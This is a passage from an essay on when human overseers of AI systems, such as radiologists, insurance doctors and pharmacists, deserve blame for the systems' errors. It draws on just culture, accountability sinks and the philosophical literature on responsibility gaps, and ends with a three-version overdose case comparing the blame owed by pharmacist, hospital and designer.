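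Some evidence supports this. In 2001 Denmark introduced confidential reporting without punishment for aviation staff, and its air traffic controllers filed more than 900 reports in the first year, far more than before. The law also made reporting compulsory, however, so the increase can't all be credited to immunity. Amy Edmondson, who studies organisations, compared eight hospital units in 1996 and found that better-led teams recorded more medication errors, not fewer as she had expected. She concluded that their members were more willing to admit and discuss mistakes, which is plausible, but eight units is a small sample. Surveys of American hospital staff have also found that many worry about mistakes counting against them. None of this research concerns people who oversee AI.

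Edmondson's result is also a reason for employers to interpret their own figures with care. If a hospital introduces just culture for the radiologists who check its AI and the number of reported misses doubles, the radiologists may be missing more errors or reporting their misses more honestly. The hospital can tell which by also planting known errors and measuring the share that radiologists catch, since that share does not depend on what they choose to report.

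Prosecutors can charge a worker regardless of the employer's policy. In December 2017 RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, used an override on an automated medicine cabinet and took out a paralysing drug instead of the sedative her patient needed. The patient died, and Vaught reported her mistake. In 2022 a jury convicted her of criminally negligent homicide, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Prosecutors said she had ignored repeated warnings, including one on the bottle's cap. Her lawyers said that nurses at the hospital routinely had to use overrides at the time. The jury evidently saw more than an honest error. Nursing organisations warned that the prosecution would discourage others from reporting mistakes. Prosecutors did not charge the hospital.

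Critics worry that just culture can shield negligence. The doctors Robert Wachter and Peter Pronovost argued in 2009 that hospitals had become too reluctant to hold individuals responsible for breaking well-established safety rules. Their main example was hand washing, which many clinicians skipped despite years of campaigns. They proposed penalties for clinicians who kept skipping it, such as temporarily losing the right to treat patients, but only after the hospital had trained its staff and removed the practical obstacles to hand washing.

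The same condition would make sense for overseers of AI. An insurer could fairly discipline a doctor who keeps signing denials without opening the files, as long as it has first given its doctors enough time to open them. If it hasn't, the insurer is largely responsible for the habit.

Just culture also has a weakness that favours managers. The people who decide whether an overseer made an honest error or acted recklessly often also set her workload. They can protect themselves by judging her harshly, but also by judging her leniently. If they call a missed tumour an honest error, console the radiologist and close the file, nobody has to explain why she had only 72 seconds to find it. The remedy is to judge managers by the same categories. A manager who didn't know that the queue had doubled may have made an honest mistake, but one who had read several warnings about it and changed nothing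 would be much harder to excuse.

### When nobody answers

A system can also fail because no one answers for it. In *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), the economist Dan Davies calls the arrangement behind such failures an accountability sink. An organisation hands a decision to a rule or process, so the people affected by the decision can speak only to employees who cannot change it. Davies argues that a person can be held accountable for a decision only to the extent that they could have changed it. Complaints about such a decision therefore reach no one who can be held accountable for it.

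One of his examples is from Schiphol airport in Amsterdam, where a shipment of 440 squirrels arrived in 1999 without the right papers. Staff of the airline KLM killed them in an industrial shredder. The public was outraged, but the staff had been following government rules, and the officials who made the rules had not chosen to shred these particular animals.

An accountability sink is in one way the opposite of a moral crumple zone, because everyone is excused for lacking control. Employees may prefer a sink, but it leaves an injured person without an explanation and gives the organisation no reason to improve.

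Patients whose care naviHealth managed may have faced something close to an accountability sink. A patient who wanted to know why payment had stopped could ask the case manager, who had a target to meet, or the medical director, who had cited the software's estimate. NaviHealth described the estimate as only a guide. In the case that Ross and Herman describe, the insurer had hired naviHealth to manage nursing-home care and declined to answer STAT's questions. The Hospitalist, citing the lawsuit, reports that only 0.2 per cent of policyholders appeal against denials, so hardly any of these decisions reached someone with the power to reverse them and a duty to give reasons.

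The same organisation can still discipline its own staff. The dismissed case manager had to answer to her employer for departing from the algorithm's estimates, not for sending patients home too soon. Under the account of accountability that Cooper and colleagues adopted, she should have answered to a different forum and for different conduct.

Rules that remove discretion can be useful. A benefits officer who cannot waive a requirement is harder to bribe or threaten, and applicants are treated more equally. But such rules become a problem when the people who wrote them cannot be reached either, because then nobody hears about the cases where the rules produce the wrong result.

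ITPro's interviewees suggest giving every important AI process a named owner. "If nobody's name is on it, it shouldn't be running," says Daria Hvizdalova, who leads AI adoption at the software company Make. Donna Wilczek of Basware, another software company, says accountability should follow "ownership of the process, not proximity to the mistake". In her view, an executive who approves an agent's role is responsible for that design, and an employee who reviews a single case is responsible only for the decision they can actually make.

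Just naming an owner could create a new crumple zone. According to ITPro, the owner therefore needs the authority to change or suspend the process. An employer can check whether that authority is real by looking at what happened the last time an owner used it. For example, if an owner missed a sales target after suspending an agent for two days, her colleagues will have noticed whether her manager held the suspension against her.

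## When does an overseer deserve blame?

A person does not deserve blame merely because their employer named them in advance as responsible for a process. Philosophers have argued for over twenty years about whether anybody deserves blame when a machine that learns causes harm.

### Harms that may be nobody's fault

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts with ordinary machines, whose manufacturers specify how they will behave. An operator who runs such a machine as specified signals that she accepts responsibility for the results. The user is responsible if a candle burns down a house in normal use, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes, because the user had no reason to expect that.

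Blame is harder to assign when a machine learns from experience. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that learns which ground is easy to cross and then drives into a hole. The operator on Earth did not send it there. The programmer can say that the algorithm was sound and that the rover went wrong because of what it learned on Mars. Since neither could have predicted the accident, Matthias thinks it would be unjust to hold either responsible.

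Matthias gives two objections to relying on a human overseer. In a footnote about a program that diagnoses lung cancer, he argues that an available expert would make the program unnecessary. He was wrong about that, since hospitals have gone on to buy plenty of AI for radiologists to check. He also argues that people cannot supervise a machine that has better information than they do or works too fast for them, and this objection has held up better.

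Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers could not control what it learned, the commander did not choose the target, and punishing a machine that cannot suffer makes no sense. Sparrow concludes that armies should not use such weapons, because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for each death.

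Sparrow accepts that requiring a person to approve each attack would avoid the problem for a while, although he expects combat to become too fast for this. But he also describes a pilot who fires after an AI system labels an aircraft as hostile, and asks whether we can still hold the pilot responsible if the label was wrong. A reviewer who sees an AI's recommendation but not the evidence behind it is in much the same position.

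### The decision to take the risk

Critics reply that Matthias and Sparrow should look for the culprit earlier, when someone decides to deploy the system. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that a commander who knowingly sends out an unpredictable weapon can be culpable if it unlawfully kills civilians. They say the same of a car company manager who puts a vehicle on the road knowing that nobody can predict its behaviour well enough, even if the manager did not foresee the particular crash.

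Sparrow anticipates this reply. He agrees that an officer who fires artillery accepts the risk that shells will land off target, but thinks the comparison fails once a weapon really chooses its own targets. He thought the machines that existed when he wrote still resembled other long-range weapons, so his objection applies only to far more independent ones. An AI system that misreads a scan is closer to a stray shell than to a disobedient soldier, so today's deployers can find little excuse in his argument.

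Schulzke's *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* answers Sparrow by pointing to the military chain of command, which already distributes responsibility. Few hospitals or insurers have a chain of command as clear. In *Uncovering the gap*, Llorca Albareda (2025) doubts that AI has created a separate problem and argues that the responsibility gap is either the problem of many hands or the question of whether groups can be responsible.

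Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, treats using such a system as delegation. The person who delegates the task shares responsibility for the results, even unforeseen ones, with the people who designed and approved the system. They deserve blame only if they were negligent or if the system's purpose did not justify the risk. In one of her examples, a self-driving car gives its passenger too few seconds to take over and injures a child. The passenger's choice to use the car connects her to the injury but does not by itself make her blameworthy. If an employer chose the system, the overseer may not even have chosen to use it.

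Some harms may still be nobody's fault. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller compare such harms to the collapse of a bridge whose builders took every reasonable precaution. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, who discuss this comparison, accept that some gaps in responsibility are tolerable. But they object that nobody has settled which precautions are reasonable for AI, and that engineers may excuse themselves too easily if they set the standard.

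### Four kinds of gap

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also think that "responsibility gap" covers four different problems:

- a culpability gap, when nobody deserves blame for a harm;
- a moral accountability gap, when people cannot explain their own decisions to each other, like a doctor who cannot tell a patient the reasons for an AI-assisted diagnosis;
- a public accountability gap, when citizens cannot get an explanation from a public body, perhaps because a private contractor wrote the software;
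- an active responsibility gap, when people do not recognise their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it.

Appointing an overseer may close one of these gaps and leave the others open. If a benefits officer carelessly approves a wrong refusal, the officer is to blame, but the claimant may still never learn why the software recommended it. Appointing the officer could even widen the active responsibility gap, if engineers take less care because they expect the officer to catch their mistakes.

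### Meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci propose meaningful human control as the remedy, an idea from the debate about autonomous weapons. They use the version that Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven published in 2018, whose two conditions featured in the hospital experiment. Both conditions apply to the machines, people and organisations as a whole.

The first condition, tracking, requires the arrangement to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people and to the relevant facts of its environment. The second, tracing, requires that for each relevant action, at least one person involved in designing, developing or using the system understands what it can and cannot do. That person must also know that others may fairly hold them responsible for the action, and be able to fulfil that role.

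Approving outputs does not guarantee that either the tracking or the tracing condition is met. Suppose an insurance doctor signs a denial without opening a file that contains a decisive reason to pay. The denial would have gone out whatever the file contained, so the arrangement did not track that reason. The doctor may not satisfy tracing either if she has never learned how the software makes mistakes.

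An approver is not always necessary. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci accept that a self-driving car in its own lane, with signs it can read, might be under meaningful human control without anyone supervising it. The person who satisfies the tracing condition could then be an engineer or manager.

Their approach spreads responsibility for the Tempe crash beyond the operator. They attribute some moral culpability to both Uber and Arizona, because the car was on that road only because Uber wanted to test unfinished software and Arizona wanted to attract technology companies. They want to avoid both impunity and the scapegoating of people who had no fair chance to prevent a harm. Impunity can arise when managers have the skill to prevent accidents but aren't motivated to, while drivers are motivated but lack the skill.

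The conditions are harder to use for judging one person, because they don't specify whose reasons are "relevant". Uber's software responded well to its engineers' wish to avoid violent braking but badly to a pedestrian's interest in surviving. We can call that a failure of tracking only if we have already decided whose reasons should count. The conditions also don't specify how much an overseer has to understand.

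### Accepting the job

One argument for blaming overseers is that they agreed to do the checking. Matthias's account of ordinary machines supports this argument, but only when the operator can control the machine. He argues that the operating manual passes responsibility to the operator because it lets her predict what the machine will do and so control it. If the manual leaves out an error the machine can make, or her employer gives her no time to follow it, she has accepted a duty without the control that should come with it.

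In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose that someone of high enough standing could sign a "blank check", accepting responsibility for whatever a military robot does. A hospital director could make a similar promise about an AI system, and patients would then know whom to ask. Such a promise can create a duty to explain, resign or pay, but it can't make the director guilty of wrongdoing. A reviewer paid by the hour has neither the standing nor the money to make such a promise.

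Economic pressure is a much better excuse when working carefully would put the overseer's job at risk, as it did for naviHealth's case managers. The usual objection is that any reviewer who needs the wage may have had no real say over her quota, so it is unfair to claim that she consented to it. But most people work because they need the money, and we still expect bus drivers to watch the road. Likewise, needing the wage does not excuse Uber's operator for streaming a television show.

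### Blame as an incentive

Another argument is that people pay more attention if they expect blame for mistakes. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think that people who can legitimately escape blame have less reason to strive for safety, attention and skill. They do not test this claim.

Blame could plausibly deter deliberate choices, such as bringing a phone to the driver's seat. It is less likely to help when a reviewer's attention drifts after hundreds of correct outputs, because she hasn't chosen to let it drift. Feeling responsible may not help much either. In a drone experiment, people with six options felt more responsible than people with one, but they were less accurate.

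The threat of blame can also backfire, because it gives doctors a reason to defer to an AI and reviewers a reason to hide their mistakes.

The incentive argument supports blaming designers and deployers at least as strongly as it supports blaming overseers. A reviewer who tries harder may catch a few more errors, but an engineer who fixes the fault prevents it in every future case. If all the blame goes to the reviewer, the engineer's employer has less reason to pay for the fix.

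### Someone for the victims to ask

Sparrow writes that the relatives of people killed in war are entitled to know who was responsible and why. Families of patients can make the same claim, and the overseer is often the easiest person for them to identify.

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2025), offers a way to meet that claim without blaming anyone. He starts with Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. If the driver dismissed the death as bad luck that had nothing to do with him, he would disrespect the child's parents. They can demand that he explain what happened, though a short answer may be enough. Kiener calls this strict moral answerability. A person is answerable for a harm if they caused it and had a duty to guard against it, even if they took every reasonable care.

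On this view, an overseer can owe a patient's family an explanation without deserving blame. She can tell them what was on her screen and why she approved it. She may not be able to explain why she had 400 cases that day, so someone from the hospital has to answer too. Kiener thinks the difficulty is having too many responsible people rather than too few, since engineers, testers, regulators and users may all be answerable for the same accident.

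Kiener's argument only partly answers Matthias and Sparrow. Matthias counted both giving an explanation and being open to resentment as forms of responsibility, and Kiener's argument covers only the explanation. A dozen people could each owe the family an explanation while none of them deserves blame. Having so many people answerable also has a practical drawback, because each can refer the family to someone else.

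It is also unclear how far Kiener's idea covers an overseer who fails to step in. In his examples, a car's user helps to cause a crash by choosing certain settings or tyres. An overseer who approves a wrong output likewise helps to cause the resulting harm. But an overseer who watches a system and misses its error has only failed to prevent the harm, so we need a further argument that this failure counts as a cause.

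### Lack of power and the search for causes

Overseers usually cannot rewrite the software, hire a colleague or extend a deadline. In the opinion article *The accountability vacuum*, Medsker and Virmani (2026) say that supposedly autonomous systems often depend on people with little status, such as junior operators on short contracts, who may then face liability. They add that blaming a failure on a system's "autonomous behavior" hides the human choices about its training, permissions and use.

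An overseer who can't change the software doesn't deserve blame for the errors it makes. But if she can reject individual outputs, she may deserve some blame for approving an error she could easily have caught.

Critics of blaming overseers also worry that it stops people from looking for other causes. Once a manager has dismissed a careless reviewer, nobody may ask why one person had so many cases. The evidence for this is mixed. At Three Mile Island and in Tempe, investigators examined management and design in detail, even though newspapers or prosecutors had focused on the operators. But those investigators worked for public bodies with a duty to find causes, and a company reviewing its own failure may have no such duty. The worry is a better reason to separate investigations from punishment than to excuse careless overseers.

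### Is blame a fixed amount?

A court that divides compensation works with a fixed total, so the jury in the Tesla case could not give the company a larger share without giving the driver a smaller one. Some experiments on blame set the same limit by asking people to divide 100 points. Carro and Lagnado did not set this limit, and in all five of their hacking stories the average ratings for the person and the AI added up to more than 100.

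Kiener also rejects the idea that there is a fixed total of responsibility to divide, quoting the philosopher Michael Zimmerman's remark that responsibility is not "to be cut up, like a pie". If two assassins shoot the same victim at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed, both are fully responsible because neither can offer the other's bullet as an excuse.

An overseer's mistake usually combines with the system's, because the AI has to be wrong and the overseer has to approve its output. Kiener gives the example of a car that crashes because its software speeds up during a brief gap in fog and its owner has fitted tyres with less grip. Neither would have caused the crash alone. The philosopher Sara Bernstein holds that each person's responsibility in such cases is proportional to their causal contribution, but theories of causation differ on how large that contribution is.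 If causing something means supplying energy to it, each person supplied only part, but if it means making a difference, each made all the difference, because the crash would not have happened without both. Kiener thinks the size of a contribution can affect the strength of someone's duty to answer, but not whether they have one.

So a designer can deserve more blame without the overseer deserving less. The designer's conduct can still excuse the overseer if it deprives her of control or knowledge. For example, if an alarm sounds too late for her to act, she is excused because she had no time. She would be equally excused if the delay were nobody's fault.

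In the hospital experiment, poor design increased the blame on the IT staff but did not reduce the nurse's. That makes sense if blaming one person more doesn't require blaming another less. But it would still be unfair to blame a real nurse just as much if the system's poor design had kept her from noticing its mistake.

### One overdose in three versions

Suppose an AI system in a hospital proposes drug doses and a pharmacist checks them. A nurse records a 70 kg patient's weight as 154 pounds. The system reads 154 as kilograms and proposes 2.2 times the correct dose, and the patient has a serious bleed. The designer had learned about this fault from another hospital six months earlier and could have fixed it in a week, but only added a warning that appears whenever a weight is in pounds.

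In the first version, the pharmacist has the patient's chart, the authority to reject any dose, and five minutes for each order. She sees the warning but approves the dose without checking because she wants to leave early.

In the second case, the hospital has set urgent doses to go out after eight seconds unless she stops them, but checking a patient's weight takes at least thirty seconds. She could stop every order that carries a warning, but a fifth of orders carry one, and many of those patients need their medicine at once.

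In the third case, she has the chart and the authority, but she also has 400 orders to check each shift. She has told her manager twice in writing that she cannot check weights at this pace, and he has told her to carry on. She misses the warning.

| | Warning ignored | Eight seconds | Overload reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist's control | Full control over this dose | Almost none | Enough to check some orders, but not all |
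| Pharmacist's knowledge | She saw the warning and could have looked up the weight | She saw the warning but had no time to find out if the dose was wrong | She knew she would miss errors, but not which ones |
| Hospital's control | It gave her enough time to check | It chose the eight seconds | It set her workload |
| Hospital's knowledge | It had no reason to doubt her | It could have timed a check | Her manager had read her reports |
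| Designer's control | It could have fixed the fault | The same | The same |
| Designer's knowledge | It knew about the fault | The same | The same |

In the first version, the pharmacist and the designer clearly deserve blame, and the hospital has the best defence of the three. The pharmacist had everything she needed to prevent the overdose, so the designer's fault does not excuse her. The designer could have removed the risk with a week's work, even if a warning and a competent pharmacist made it small.

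In the second case, the pharmacist does not deserve blame for the overdose. Matthias similarly excuses a technician who loses a remote-controlled Mars rover in a sandstorm because radio signals take 20 minutes to reach it. If the pharmacist had been looking at her phone, she would deserve criticism for that but not blame for the bleed, since even an attentive pharmacist could not have finished the check. The operator in Tempe, by contrast, probably had enough time to prevent the crash. Blame for the bleed belongs to the designer and to whoever allowed only eight seconds for the check.

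The third version is the hardest. The pharmacist's reports of the overload mean that her manager cannot plead ignorance, but they also prove that she knew patients were at risk and kept working. Whether she should have refused depends on what would have happened if she had. If the pharmacy would have closed for the afternoon and left patients without medicine, carrying on may have been the safest choice, and she deserves little or no blame for a warning she missed. She would deserve more blame if she had noticed the warning and approved the dose anyway, because her reports would not excuse an error she had time to catch.

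Her manager knew about the problem but may not have had the money to hire anyone. If he passed her reports on, the directors who controlled the budget also knew and could have acted. If he kept them to himself, he deserves more of the blame. Saying that "the hospital" was at fault is therefore too broad.

Now suppose that nobody could have known about the fault with pounds and kilograms. The overdose then starts to look like one of Matthias's gaps, because the designer could not have prevented it and neither could the pharmacist, who had only eight seconds to check. But the hospital could have timed the pharmacist's work and discovered that she had no time to check anything. It did not have to foresee this particular error to know that she could not catch one. It would have a good excuse only if running the system without a proper check was better for patients than the alternatives, as it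 might be in a remote clinic with no pharmacist at all.
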